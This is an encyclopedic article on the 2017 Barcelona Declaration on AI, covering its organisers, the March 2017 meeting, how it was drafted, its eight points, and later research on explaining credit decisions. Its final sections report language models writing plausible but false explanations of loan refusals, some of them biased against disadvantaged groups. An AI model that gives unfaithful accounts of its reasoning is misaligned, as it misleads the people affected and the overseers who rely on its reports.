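# The 2017 Barcelona Declaration on Artificial Intelligence: Drafting, Meeting and Signatories

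## The organisers and the plan for a declaration

The Barcelona Declaration on artificial intelligence (below, simply "the Declaration") is a short statement in eight points, dated 8 March 2017, on how people in Europe should build, test, fund and use artificial intelligence (AI). Two senior AI researchers, Luc Steels and Ramón López de Mántaras, organised the two-day meeting in Barcelona that led to it. In *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence in Europe* (2018), they reprinted the text with a commentary and described it as a code of conduct for AI researchers and application developers. The Declaration is unrelated to the 1996 Barcelona declaration on linguistic rights and the 2024 Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information. The University of Barcelona reports that the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), whose AI institute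 put the 2017 text on the web, has joined the 2024 declaration.

### Steels and López de Mántaras

Steels came to AI from the study of language. In a 2017 interview, TU Delft's *Luc Steels*, he recalls studying languages and literature in Antwerp without any computers around, then arriving in 1977 at MIT's AI laboratory, where Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert advised him. He later joined Schlumberger, an oil services company, and helped build the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from oil exploration. It was one of the first industrial expert systems, programs that apply the rules human specialists say they follow. He founded the AI laboratory of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in the early 1980s and became founding director of Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris in 1996, according to HKW's *Luc Steels*, a biographical note from the Berlin arts centre. From the late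 1990s he mainly studied how languages arise and change, by letting software agents and robots develop a vocabulary among themselves.

Steels also based his doubts about machine learning on language. In an interview, he said that a statistical system predicts only from the past, whereas people coin words and reuse grammatical constructions on the spot. He also complained about funding. He said that Belgian laboratories depended on European grants, that reviewers in 1992 had dismissed one of his proposals because they thought genetic algorithms (programs that imitate natural selection) would never find an application, and that Flanders needed something like a large institute with steady funding. The second point of the Declaration makes the same complaint about Europe as a whole and demands laboratories with "structural (as opposed to project-based) funding". Steels gave the interview some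 months after the Barcelona meeting, so it is evidence of his concerns but not of who wrote that phrase.

López de Mántaras trained in physics in Toulouse and in computing in Berkeley and Barcelona, and has worked in AI since the mid-1970s. He founded CSIC's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) and was its director in 2017. He researches how computers and humanoid robots can learn from experience, and how AI can be applied to music. *Towards artificial intelligence* (López de Mántaras, 2018), which he submitted nine months after the meeting, discusses why machines need common-sense knowledge to approach general intelligence, while acknowledging that the analysis of large amounts of data had brought spectacular progress. In a later interview, Barcelona City Council's *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, he argued that because the big technology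 companies own the data and the computers, universities have room to work on reasoning systems and on hybrids of knowledge and data. He also wanted algorithms to pass something like a vehicle inspection before being sold, an idea close to the Declaration's fourth point, on reliability.

The organisers' own 2018 paper in AI Communications is the fullest account of how the Declaration came about. Steels had started the journal with the Dutch researcher Bob Wielinga, and López de Mántaras was a former editor-in-chief.

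Some of the bodies behind the meeting deal with biology, which may seem odd for a statement on AI. One of them, the Institute of Evolutionary Biology (IBE), was connected to the meeting through Steels, who worked there because he wanted to learn how evolutionary biologists think. IBE is a joint institute of Pompeu Fabra University and CSIC. Steels had held his post since 2011 with funding from ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies, which funds senior research posts in Catalonia. The host was B·Debate, a programme of scientific debates that Biocat, the Catalan body for the life sciences, ran with the "la Caixa" Foundation.

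IIIA-CSIC, at Bellaterra outside Barcelona, was the only institution on the list devoted to AI. Its exact role is unclear. According to Biocat's announcement of the result, *Global experts agree on declaration for proper use and development*, IIIA-CSIC and IBE convened the experts with B·Debate. Steels and López de Mántaras credit the two institutes and ICREA only with "support". Neither account gives funding or staff figures. The director of IIIA-CSIC certainly co-organised the meeting, and the institute's website carried the text and collected signatures.

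### Two kinds of AI

The first point of the Declaration divides AI into two kinds, and the organisers arranged the technical talks along the same line.

Knowledge-based AI works from the top down. Developers ask people which concepts and rules they use to solve a problem, put the answers into a formal language and turn the result into software. The Declaration dates its practical use from the late 1970s, and the Dipmeter Advisor is a typical example. Data-driven AI, the Declaration's name for machine learning, works from the bottom up. An algorithm extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data about human activity and uses them to predict, to fill in missing data or to imitate what people did in similar conditions. The best-known method is deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks with many layers. López de Mántaras traces the excitement of the following years to 2012,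 when a group of researchers in Canada trained such a network to recognise objects in photographs. By his figures, it got 85% right, while the best earlier algorithms got at most 70%.

The Declaration builds a statement on ethics around a technical distinction because the two kinds of AI differ in how well their decisions can be explained. In a loan decision, one of the Declaration's own examples, a program made of explicit rules can show the applicant which rule went against them. A neural network has only a large set of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as a reason. Steels and López de Mántaras infer that the two kinds raise "quite different" legal and ethical issues, and they point out that builders of knowledge-based systems had worked out adequate methods of explanation in the 1980s. Later in the same paper they soften the contrast. They write that a good explanation should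 justify a decision and not merely trace it, for instance by showing why the system gave one answer and not another, and that knowledge-based systems also need explanations of this kind.

The organisers wanted to combine knowledge-based and data-driven AI. According to the Declaration, knowledge-based AI had done best in intellectual tasks such as expert problem solving, and data-driven AI in perception, intuition and robotic action, so only a combination would realise the field's full potential. Steels similarly told TU Delft that there were "two roads to AI", and that data-driven systems would need help from the older, knowledge-based approach to be explainable. Data-driven systems were also fragile, and a minimal change to a picture could make one identify an elephant where it had just identified a flower. The knowledge-based approach was limited by the labour of extracting knowledge from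 experts. Both organisers had long experience of knowledge-based AI, while most of the money and attention at the time was going to data-driven AI.

### Other principles, and the case for a European text

Many principles for AI already existed by March 2017. The best known came from a conference held at Asilomar in California from 5 to 8 January by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how they were written. Before the conference, the staff collected existing views on how to manage AI, condensed them into a list and surveyed the attendees. Small groups then revised the list on site, sometimes producing competing versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for every version. The final 23 principles each had the backing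 of at least 90% of the participants. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported that more than 1,500 people had signed them by 31 January (CSER, 2017).

Steels and López de Mántaras name three efforts besides Asilomar. The IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, had a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. The Partnership on AI, an industry consortium announced in September 2016, included Amazon, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft among its founders. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was due to apply from 2018, and the organisers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

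Politics had meanwhile made the subject more urgent. Commentators were suggesting that Donald Trump's campaign had used AI to tailor its messages to individual voters. B·Debate, which hosted the meeting, repeats that suggestion in its Spanish synopsis, *Inteligencia artificial* (2017). It also recalls that "post-truth" was the word of the year in 2016 and cites the World Economic Forum's warning about massive digital misinformation. The organisers shared the worry, though not quite consistently. Their 2018 paper begins its list of dangers with algorithms that shape who talks to whom and which "facts" spread online. Later in the paper, they complain that people call all sorts of digital media AI when AI's role in them is often "non-existent", and that the field might be blamed for fake news it had no part in.

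The organisers give two reasons for a separate initiative in Barcelona. It would stimulate debate within Europe, since the other initiatives were "primarily in the Anglo–American sphere". It would also give a voice to European AI developers and researchers, since social scientists, legal experts and business consultancies had so far dominated the discussion of ethical AI.

The first reason is fairly well supported. The Asilomar conference was held in California and had a strong British contingent. All three co-founders of CSER gave talks or sat on panels, and colleagues came from sister institutes in Cambridge and Oxford. The data protection regulation, which the organisers list themselves, is harder to reconcile with this reason because it is European.

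The second reason is much weaker, at least as a description of Asilomar. An early count in the online magazine Inverse listed 892 AI or robotics researchers and 1,445 other signers. A later count in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) listed 1,200 and 2,342. Researchers made up more than a third of the signers both times. The others cannot all be counted as lawyers and consultants, since anyone outside AI and robotics could sign. According to the news site Gizmodo, conference attendees included engineers, programmers and roboticists as well as economists, philosophers and legal scholars. Most of the rest of the organisers' list does not fit their complaint either. Engineers ran the IEEE initiative, and companies that build AI set up the Partnership. Only the data protection regulation was mainly the work of lawyers and legislators.

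A narrower claim, that AI researchers working in Europe had not had much of a say, is still defensible. Of the nine signers whom the Future of Life Institute quoted in its account of Asilomar, only two had a post at a university in continental Europe: Toby Walsh, a guest professor in Berlin, and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua, who was on leave at IBM and who spoke in Barcelona two months later. Nine people picked for their quotations are not a representative sample, but the count is consistent with the organisers' first reason. The publisher, IOS Press, combined the two reasons in its press release, *Guiding the smart growth of artificial intelligence* (2018), which described the debate as dominated by "US and UK social scientists, legal experts, and business consultancy firms". That claim is stronger than the one the organisers made in the paper, and harder to defend.

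The organisers also differed from Asilomar on long-term risk, which they do not list among their reasons but which may have mattered as much. The last five of the 23 Asilomar principles concern the longer term, including catastrophic or existential risks, AI systems that improve themselves, and superintelligence. Steels and López de Mántaras write that "to researchers in the field" the danger of machines taking over "seems far-fetched", and they turn to harms already present. This overstates agreement in the field, since hundreds of AI researchers had just signed a text calling for people to plan for existential risks. Signing did not always mean agreeing on priorities, though. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed, took a position close to the organisers' when he told FLI that talk of imminent superhuman AI was a distraction from nearer problems such as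 job loss.

### The invitation

The organisers planned the declaration before the debate took place. ODYCCEUS, a European research project to which Steels belonged, published *Invitation to B-debate, Barcelona 8 March 2017* (2017). The invitation is undated, but it directs readers to a registration page and describes the event as still to come. Its last announcement is that the "main outcome of the debate will be captured in a manifesto", titled "The Barcelona Declaration for the Proper Development and Use of AI in Europe". The finished text has the same title, except that it uses "Usage" instead of "Use" and spells out "AI".

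The invitation also lists three worries, each with a question. The first was that political chatbots and targeted propaganda were polarising society and affecting elections, and the question was whether democracy was in danger. The second was that deep learning could not explain how it had reached a decision, and the question was whether anyone could make AI accountable. The third was that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons acted on their own decisions, and the question was whether they needed limits and who was responsible when something went wrong. All three worries reappear in the Declaration as its points on identity, accountability and autonomy, so the organisers had settled much of the agenda, as well as the title, in advance.

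Neither of the two reasons from the 2018 paper appears in the invitation. ODYCCEUS did not present the event as a reply to Anglo-American initiatives or as a break from lawyers and social scientists. It advertised "experts in social science, communication science, and law" as one reason to attend. The organisers may well have had both reasons in mind in early 2017, but the written evidence for them dates from the following year.

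B·Debate later wrote that the Declaration was proposed and agreed during the meeting, at the prompting of the meeting's two leaders. The idea of a declaration must have come earlier, because the invitation had already advertised it. The invitation contains no draft, so the wording may still have been proposed and agreed at the meeting.

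## The meeting of 7 and 8 March 2017 and the drafting

The meeting, titled "Artificial Intelligence: Dreams, Risks, and Reality", took place at CosmoCaixa, the science museum of the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona. The first day was a small workshop and the second a public event. Steels and López de Mántaras print the programme in *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, and it lists thirteen speakers besides themselves. The main written source for what the speakers argued is the Spanish synopsis by B·Debate, which sorts their remarks by theme rather than by day. It includes no remarks from five of the thirteen, and it mixes in press quotations from people who were not on the programme, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Pierre Baldi.

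Eight of the thirteen speakers worked in AI, robotics or language technology. The others were a political scientist, a constitutional lawyer, two online media researchers and a city official. Six speakers worked in or near Barcelona, and none worked in Britain. Francesca Rossi, who had also been at Asilomar, had liked a similar mix there. *Francesca Rossi Interview* (Conn, 2017) quotes her praising a conference with experts from many disciplines, "not just AI people".

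### The workshop on 7 March

In the first session, the organisers wanted to know whether AI was ready for large-scale deployment and what research would make it more trustworthy. Companies were already using AI to select news, diagnose patients, price insurance and steer cars. Marcello Pelillo, who directed the European Centre for Living Technology in Venice, and Hector Geffner, head of the AI group at Pompeu Fabra University, opened the discussion.

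B·Debate quotes Pelillo on the opacity of neural networks. He held that people must be able to explain a decision in some situations, for instance when a system influences a judge or a social institution, and more generally where someone's autonomy and dignity are at stake. The synopsis contrasts this with Baldi's remark from the press that people trust their own brains all the time without knowing how they work. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because judges, who cannot describe their neurons either, have to give reasons that a higher court can examine. The Declaration's fifth point is stricter than Pelillo's remark because it makes accountability a condition for deploying AI at all.

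Geffner was sceptical about how far the technology had come. In his slides, which survive as Geffner (2017) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good*, he argued that machine learning had produced impressive applications but no general intelligence. He considered learning to associate a stimulus with a response important but insufficient, and said it brought no flexibility, understanding or explanation.

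The second half of Geffner's slides, like their title, fits better with the workshop's other session, on AI and society. He listed good uses of AI, such as care for the elderly and personal tutors, and bad ones, such as war and the "abdication" of human responsibility. He then showed six of the 23 Asilomar principles, including safety, transparency and shared benefit. He remarked that they were all nice, but asked how anyone could make them "more than just good intentions".

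His own answer was political. He called neoliberalism, which he defined as the ideology of free-market capitalism, the "elephant in the room". He said that corporations talked about the common good while trying not to pay taxes, and that some successful politicians had tried to kill the notion of society. He also asked why people demanded that AI serve the common good but did not demand the same of technology in general, or of economics. He argued that societies had to balance individual and society, market and morals, and consumer and citizen, and that anyone who wanted good AI could not ignore culture and politics.

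Geffner directed the question at Asilomar, but it applies equally to the text that Steels presented the next day. The Declaration partly answers it. It proposes agencies to validate AI applications before widespread use, and a mandatory way of telling machines from people online. Only legislators and regulators can meet these demands and the condition on accountability, and the six principles on Geffner's slide include nothing so concrete. The Declaration does not address the economic half of his objection. It recommends AI as a new way to link producers and consumers and calls for companies to invest more, but does not mention taxes or the power of large firms. Its signatories also take on no duty that an outsider could check. Steels and López de Mántaras conceded in the 2018 paper that nobody had yet set up a way to certify AI systems, and that no set of rules could stop unscrupulous people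 from misusing them.

The workshop's second session dealt with AI's effects on society. The organisers observed that AI served mainly commercial purposes, that many applications were manipulative, and that companies ignored privacy to collect enough data for statistical learning. They asked whether AI could also serve the common good and who would pay for that. The session opened with contributions from Camilo Cristancho, a political scientist, and Antoni Roig, a professor of constitutional law, both at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Cristancho spoke about "echo chambers", in which people gather with others like themselves. B·Debate has no record of what Roig said. None of the eight points mentions privacy.

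### The public talks on 8 March

Carme Torras, a roboticist at another CSIC institute, opened the public day by discussing AI in film and literature. B·Debate quotes her view that "humans are more dangerous than robots" today. Her group was building robots that help dependent people to dress, and she pointed to robots already at work in warehouses and at reception desks. She was also interested in robot pets designed to show and provoke emotions, because people tend to feel that there is a human inside the machine. She saw this tendency as one source of the new field of "roboethics". She mainly asked how human nature would change as people dealt more with robots, and whether anyone could predict it. She thought science fiction was useful here because writers can use it to work through possible scenarios in advance, and she had written a novel herself. In *AI*, López de Mántaras, Sierra and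 Almeda describe the English edition, *The Vestigial Heart*, as course material with 24 ethics questions in an appendix.

Four technical talks followed, two on each kind of AI. Guus Schreiber of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam spoke on the semantic web, a way of describing online information so that programs can process its meaning, and Walter Daelemans of the University of Antwerp spoke on language processing. Joan Serrà of Telefónica's research division covered deep learning. Francisco Martin, president of BigML, a machine-learning company in Oregon, spoke on why the industrial impact of machine learning was growing so fast. He is the only one of the four in the synopsis. He argued that the techniques had hardly changed in recent years and that only the amount of data had grown. He also said that many people were "reinventing the wheel at the same time", and that the work was still largely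 manual and took a great deal of human experience. The Declaration's third point, by contrast, lists "a maturation of AI technologies" first among the causes of the boom.

The session on social media focused on filter bubbles, which may form when an algorithm chooses content according to a person's past preferences. The person then sees more of what they already believe, and less nuance and variety. Cornelius Puschmann of the Hans Bredow Institute in Hamburg was not very worried. He said that journalism researchers had been studying the matter for fifty years, and that people were frightened by the sense of losing control to something non-human. B·Debate supports this with an experiment on Facebook users. More than half had not known that an algorithm selected the posts they saw, and their first reaction was surprise and anger. Some months after the researchers had shown them how it worked,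 they were about as satisfied as before and used Facebook more. This fits Puschmann's explanation of the fear but does not show whether the fear is justified, because satisfied users may still be reading a narrow range of views.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computational social scientist working in Italy, said researchers were still debating whether algorithms create the bubbles or people naturally tend toward them. He was more certain about echo chambers. His research confirmed that they exist and that opinions reinforce each other inside them in much the same way whatever the topic. The most active users tended to believe conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism. When someone published accurate information to debunk these theories, the believers held them more firmly.

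B·Debate nevertheless states in its list of conclusions that AI applied to big data "is creating" echo chambers and filter bubbles on social networks, a stronger claim than either speaker made. The Declaration avoids this mistake by not discussing echo chambers, filter bubbles or how platforms select news. Its sixth point deals with chatbots that pass themselves off as human, but labelling chatbots would do little about the groups that Quattrociocchi described, whose members are mostly real people convincing each other.

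Rossi spoke in the last session, on making AI safe and beneficial. She argued that systems must be able to tell ethically acceptable results from unacceptable ones, even when they only advise people. Doctors, she said, will not trust an advisory program that follows no ethical code. Programmers could give a machine the existing code of a profession, but these codes have many gaps that people fill with common sense, which is hard to program. A kitchen robot would need common sense to avoid cooking the family cat when the fridge is empty, even if it calculates that the cat would make an acceptable meal. Rossi still thought that machines could be given common sense and said that researchers were studying several ways to do it. She added that the attempt might help people behave more ethically themselves, because they would have to become aware of their own standards.

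Her argument poses a problem for the Declaration's seventh point, under which developers would embed "clear rules" in autonomous systems, because a rule that is clear to people may be full of gaps for a machine. Steels and López de Mántaras came close to admitting this when they wrote in the 2018 paper that building moral decision-making into AI systems needs much deeper exploration before anyone can use it.

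Francesca Bria, Barcelona's commissioner for technology and digital innovation, spoke last, on technologies for the democratic city. After a panel discussion, Steels presented the Declaration.

### Who drafted the text

None of the accounts identifies who wrote the Declaration, and they differ on how it came about. Biocat reported after the event that the experts "drafted a manifesto", which Steels and López de Mántaras had promoted. B·Debate described it as "proposed and agreed" during the meeting. Biocat ran B·Debate, so these two sources are not independent. La Vanguardia reported in a subheading to *Barcelona define las bases de la inteligencia artificial en Europa* that the experts had agreed on a declaration demanding more control and transparency.

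The organisers' account in the 2018 paper is more reserved. They write that the Declaration "came out of a workshop" and that Steels presented it at the end of the second day, after which most participants signed. They describe no drafting session. In a Barcelona City Council interview some years later, the interviewer called López de Mántaras one of the Declaration's "promoters" and, with Steels, its driving force.

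Some of the sequence is well documented. The invitation from ODYCCEUS shows that the title and the plan for a manifesto existed before the meeting. By the end of 8 March there was a text that Steels could present and others could sign. Biocat announced that it would appear "in the coming weeks", so it was not yet public.

The rest is inference, but most likely the two organisers, or one of them, brought a draft, which the participants discussed and approved. The second day had nine talks and a panel before the presentation, so a group could hardly have written a text of this length from scratch except during or after the first day's workshop. There is no known record of surveys or votes in Barcelona like those at Asilomar.

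The contents also suggest that the speakers did not write the text together, since it would then probably include more of their concerns. Privacy and filter bubbles are missing, and so are autonomous weapons, although both the invitation and Rossi had raised them. This evidence is not conclusive. Steels and López de Mántaras later explained that they had wanted to keep to ethical issues of AI in the narrow sense, which could explain why privacy and filter bubbles are missing, but hardly why weapons are. The participants may also have changed individual passages without anyone recording it. The word "agreed" in the synopsis is consistent with a prepared draft, but Biocat's "drafted" is harder to reconcile with one unless its press office used the word loosely.

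It is not possible to tell how the two men divided the work. Steels presented the text and is the first author of the 2018 paper, so he is the more likely author of the first draft. But López de Mántaras later treated the wording as his own. *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?* (López de Mántaras and Brunet, 2023) opens with the Declaration's definition of AI and its description of the two kinds, almost word for word in Spanish and with a reference to the 2018 paper. The Declaration includes "insight learning", a term from psychology, among the concerns of knowledge-based AI, but the Spanish article has "aprendizaje profundo", or deep learning, which its next paragraph correctly assigns to data-driven AI. This looks like a translation error. It might mean that López de Mántaras had not chosen the original phrase, but Brunet may equally have translated the passage.

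### Six points and eight

B·Debate describes the Declaration as a code of conduct with six points, while the published text has eight. The six correspond to points three to eight, in the same order but under partly different names.

| Published text | B·Debate's synopsis | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | No such point | The synopsis does not distinguish knowledge-based from data-driven AI |
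| 2. Investment | A closing appeal outside the six points | Similar content, much shorter |
| 3. Prudence | Prudence | The synopsis adds that some problems may never be solved |
| 4. Reliability | Reliability | In the synopsis the European Parliament has created an agency for robotics and AI; in the published text it has decided to create one |
| 5. Accountability | Transparency | The synopsis does not make accountability a condition for deployment |
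| 6. Identity | Responsibility | The synopsis does not mention watermarks or tracing those responsible |
| 7. Autonomy | Restricted autonomy | Almost none |
| 8. Maintaining human knowledge | The human role | The synopsis does not mention companies that replace staff with AI |

One possible explanation is that the text presented on 8 March had six points and the organisers added two before publication. The headings give this some support. Biocat listed the principles as prudence, transparency, responsibility and reliability when it announced the still unpublished Declaration. All four are headings in the synopsis, but only two are headings in the published text. The remark that some problems may never be solved also has no counterpart in the published version, and someone merely summarising the text would have had little reason to invent it.

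But other details suggest that the synopsis is a shortened version of a fuller text. Biocat's announcement already included the proposal to make chatbots traceable, which the synopsis omits. It also included the call for investment, so the second point existed in substance from the start. Only the first point, on scope, has no equivalent in either account, although the synopsis opens by defining AI as a computational system able to emulate functions of the human brain, which is very nearly how that point begins. (Geffner's slides define AI differently, as the part of computer science that studies intelligent behaviour, so the phrase probably did not come from him.) The synopsis also links to the web page where people could sign, so whoever wrote it could probably have read the finished text. A writer addressing the general public may have dropped the technical distinction and moved the appeal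 for money to the end. The headings and a few sentences probably did change after 8 March, but there is little evidence that whole points were added later.

The editing continued after publication. Steels and López de Mántaras present the version in their 2018 paper as the complete text, dated 8 March 2017, but the words "hybrid AI" in its first point carry a reference to a BBC podcast from 2018. Someone must have added at least the reference later, and with the wrong number, judging by the podcast's title, "Algorithm overlords". In their conclusion, the two authors return to "Use", the word in the invitation's title.

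### What IIIA-CSIC did

IIIA-CSIC co-organised the meeting, and its director promoted the Declaration with Steels. What else the institute contributed to the event is unknown. In a footnote to their editorial, López de Mántaras and colleagues again mention only "support". None of the thirteen speakers came from the institute.

The institute also hosted the web page for reading, signing and discussing the Declaration, and the 2018 paper refers readers to it for the list of signatories. López de Mántaras and Brunet still cited the page in 2023 as the source of the original text. There is no evidence that the institute as a body wrote or formally adopted the Declaration, or that any of its researchers other than the director worked on the wording.

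## What the eight points say

Only the second of the eight points addresses anyone directly, calling on European funding agencies and companies to spend more. The others mostly use phrases such as "we should" or "it is necessary" and leave open who should act. The organisers described the text as a code of conduct for researchers and developers, but most of the work it sets out would fall to legislators, regulators and the organisations that use AI.

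### Scope, investment and prudence

The first point defines AI and divides it into knowledge-based and data-driven, without making any demand. The organisers' paper, *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, explains that the definition was included because people had begun to use "AI" for operations research, business modelling and statistics. The organisers preferred to call these data science and leave them out of the ethical debate. The division is now dated, because the Declaration lists language processing and problem solving as emphases of knowledge-based AI, but the language models that now do both are data-driven by its own definition.

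The second point is a request for investment "at a scale which is adequate for the challenge", with no figure given. The money should benefit every European region and pay for a network of laboratories with stable funding, the training of "AI engineers" and better conditions for start-ups. The most specific request is for open resources that anyone could build on, such as text collections, software frameworks and ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a field). Many of these are specific to one language or culture, so Europe would have to pay for its own for applications to suit all its regions. By 2018 the organisers could cite one European Union funding call, worth 20 million euros, that matched the request, but they still found concrete action rare.

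The third point, on prudence, is for people who apply AI. Knowledge-based systems need human experts and enough time and money to analyse what they know, while data-driven systems need plenty of good data and carefully chosen algorithms and settings. The signatories want researchers to spell out such conditions in much more detail, because an application that ignores them is "potentially very harmful".

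In their 2018 summary of this point, the organisers called for honest communication, which the original wording does not mention. By then they had in mind a press scandal over two programs that Facebook researchers had trained to negotiate with each other. The programs drifted into garbled English, and newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the experiment down in alarm, though the researchers had never mentioned stopping it for that reason. The organisers feared that such stories would raise expectations nobody could meet and bring on another "AI winter" (a collapse of interest and funding, as the field had known before), but this has not happened.

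### Reliability and the European agency

The fourth point is that people should test AI for reliability and security, particularly in medicine and robotics, just as they test other artificial systems. Engineers had developed testing procedures for knowledge-based systems in the 1980s and 1990s, but these were "still lacking" for data-driven AI.

Developers usually test a learned system by setting aside some of their examples, fitting the system to the rest and measuring how well it does on the examples it has not seen. This exposes a system that has only memorised its training data. But both sets usually come from the same collection, so a good score mainly shows that the system can handle more cases of the same kind. Cases in real use can differ, because applicants fill in forms wrongly or a recession changes who can repay a loan.

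Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a credit-scoring system with this problem. They trained it on 80% of a set of 32,581 loan applications and tested it on the rest. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it rated the defaulter as the greater risk about 95% of the time. But when they altered the inputs by 1%, the estimated risk of default changed by nearly eight percentage points on average, and the error in its probabilities was more than twice the limit they had set. A lender who saw only the 95% figure would have thought the system ready. Pratama and Tseng also did not test how the system would perform in a changing economy, which they consider the main reason credit models fail in use.

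The Declaration proposes that researchers first develop adequate methods of validation. A network of national agencies, or one central European agency, would then apply these methods and have the authority to approve AI applications "before they are put into widespread usage". The Declaration does not specify how an agency should treat systems already in use. It suggests a possible agency for this role by mentioning that the European Parliament "has recently decided to create an agency for robotics and AI".

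The European Parliament had only asked the European Commission "to consider the designation of" such an agency. It did so in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution adopted on 16 February, less than three weeks before the Barcelona meeting. Later passages of the resolution refer to the agency "if created". The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but it had to give reasons if it refused (EU Reporter, 2017). It replied in May with plans on product liability, research funding, and certification and insurance for self-driving cars, according to the National Law Review. In August, *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), an article for Parliament's research service, still described the agency as something Parliament had called on the Commission to propose.

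In their 2018 paper the organisers corrected the mistake only in part. They wrote that Parliament had recommended an agency "tasked with certification". The resolution proposes an agency but gives it other tasks: advising public authorities, monitoring the uses of robots, identifying good standards and recommending regulation. The agency might also have kept a register of advanced robots. Where the resolution mentions certification, it only restates that a product should need it in just one member state. Even if the Commission had agreed to the agency at once, it would have needed a different mandate to do what the Declaration called for.

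### Accountability and the refused loan

The fifth point makes the strictest demand, that people affected by an AI system's decision should be able to get an explanation in language they understand and to "challenge the decision with reasoned arguments". The text mentions loans, parole, insurance and taxation.

One applicant in Pratama and Tseng's data was a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 and no recorded default, who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. A lender with a rule-based system might have a rule against lending more than half of a person's annual income. The program would compare the two numbers and apply the rule, and the lender could tell the applicant which rule it was. The applicant could then object that the income figure is out of date, or ask for $45,000 instead.

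A neural network provides no such rule. Each of its units computes something like *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where the *x*'s are inputs such as age, income and loan amount, the *w*'s and *b* are numbers fitted to past loans, and *f* is a fixed curve. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer produces a score. Pratama and Tseng combined a network of this kind with four models built from decision trees. Judging by its layer sizes, the network has more than 300,000 fitted weights. The combined model estimated this applicant's chance of default at 94%, above the cut-off of 36%.

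Reading the weights would not explain why the system gave an applicant a particular risk estimate. No single weight represents "this person wants to borrow too much", because the effect of one input depends on the others. In this system, a high income could raise the estimated risk if the loan was large and lower it otherwise. Pratama and Tseng worked out the effect of income for 100 applicants, and it moved the estimate in its more common direction for only 53% of them.

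The Declaration makes accountability "a precondition for deployment". The organisers argued in 2018 that developers have to build it in at the design stage, and that regulation after a system is in use comes too late. The Declaration also acknowledges that data-driven systems were "currently unable" to explain their decisions. Taken literally, the fifth point would therefore have kept neural networks out of decisions on loans, parole, insurance and tax in 2017 and until the problem was solved. It would also have ruled out the machine-learning filters for job applications that the organisers later criticised. The point probably does not cover speech recognition, which decides nothing about a person, but the text draws no clear boundary.

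Parliament's resolution contains a similar principle, that it should always be possible to give the rationale for any AI-assisted decision with a substantive impact on someone's life. The Declaration goes further and says that systems should not be widely used until they meet this standard.

The parole example is less well supported than the loan example. In the 2018 paper, the organisers blame the obscurity of parole decisions on "the black box nature of deep learning", but the article they cite, judging by its title, is about human-like biases that programs learn from text.

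### Whether learned systems can now explain themselves

By 2026 learned systems could produce explanations in ordinary language. In one common method, a technique called SHAP estimates how far each input pushed the score up or down by averaging its effect over all possible combinations of inputs, and a language model then turns these estimates into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes an example, a letter telling an applicant that 48 months is far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and that their credit history counted in their favour. The letter meets the fifth point's requirement in form.

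The prose may still be wrong. In the $92,000 case, the figures showed that the loan amount was by far the biggest reason for the high score, while the applicant's age, income and venture plan slightly lowered it. The language model wrote that all three raised the risk and omitted the loan amount. An applicant who answered that letter would have been disputing factors that had not raised the score. Pratama and Tseng used a small model and stress that one case gives no failure rate. Van den Bulck and colleagues tried five models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, work and education, and also found plausible but false statements. A more faithful model removed the differences in accuracy between social groups. When the prompt disclosed attributes such as sex or race, models also gave some disadvantaged groups less explanation or described them more negatively.

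Readers cannot easily tell a true explanation from a merely convincing one. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) reports that underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred the explanations of a language model trained for mortgage approvals to those of an untuned model. They rated qualities including clarity and trust, but people can trust a clear explanation that does not match the model's computation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that language models' explanations of their own decisions are often plausible but may have nothing to do with how the models reached those decisions.

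There is also no agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the factors the explanation mentions and checks whether the model still reaches the same result. Another removes those factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose the size of a loan and a poor repayment record would each have been enough for a refusal. An explanation that mentions only the size passes the first test and fails the second. The choice of test matters in practice because lenders in the United States must already give the "principal reasons" for a refusal.

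Rule-based decisions run into the same difficulty when several rules apply. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a public housing programme that turns down a family because they have too many assets and also own a suitable home. A language model, given the rules, correctly explained that the assets were over the limit. But if the family reduced their assets and applied again, the programme would refuse them again because of the home. A useful explanation has to include something from every independent reason for the refusal. In six of the seven rule systems the paper examined, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons. In such cases, explanations from the five leading commercial models offered a possible way to overcome the refusal 92 to 99% of the time, but some smaller models failed on most of them.

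This weakens the Declaration's contrast but doesn't remove it. A rule-based system can compute every reason for a refusal exactly if someone asks for all of them, but nobody can do the same for a large neural network.

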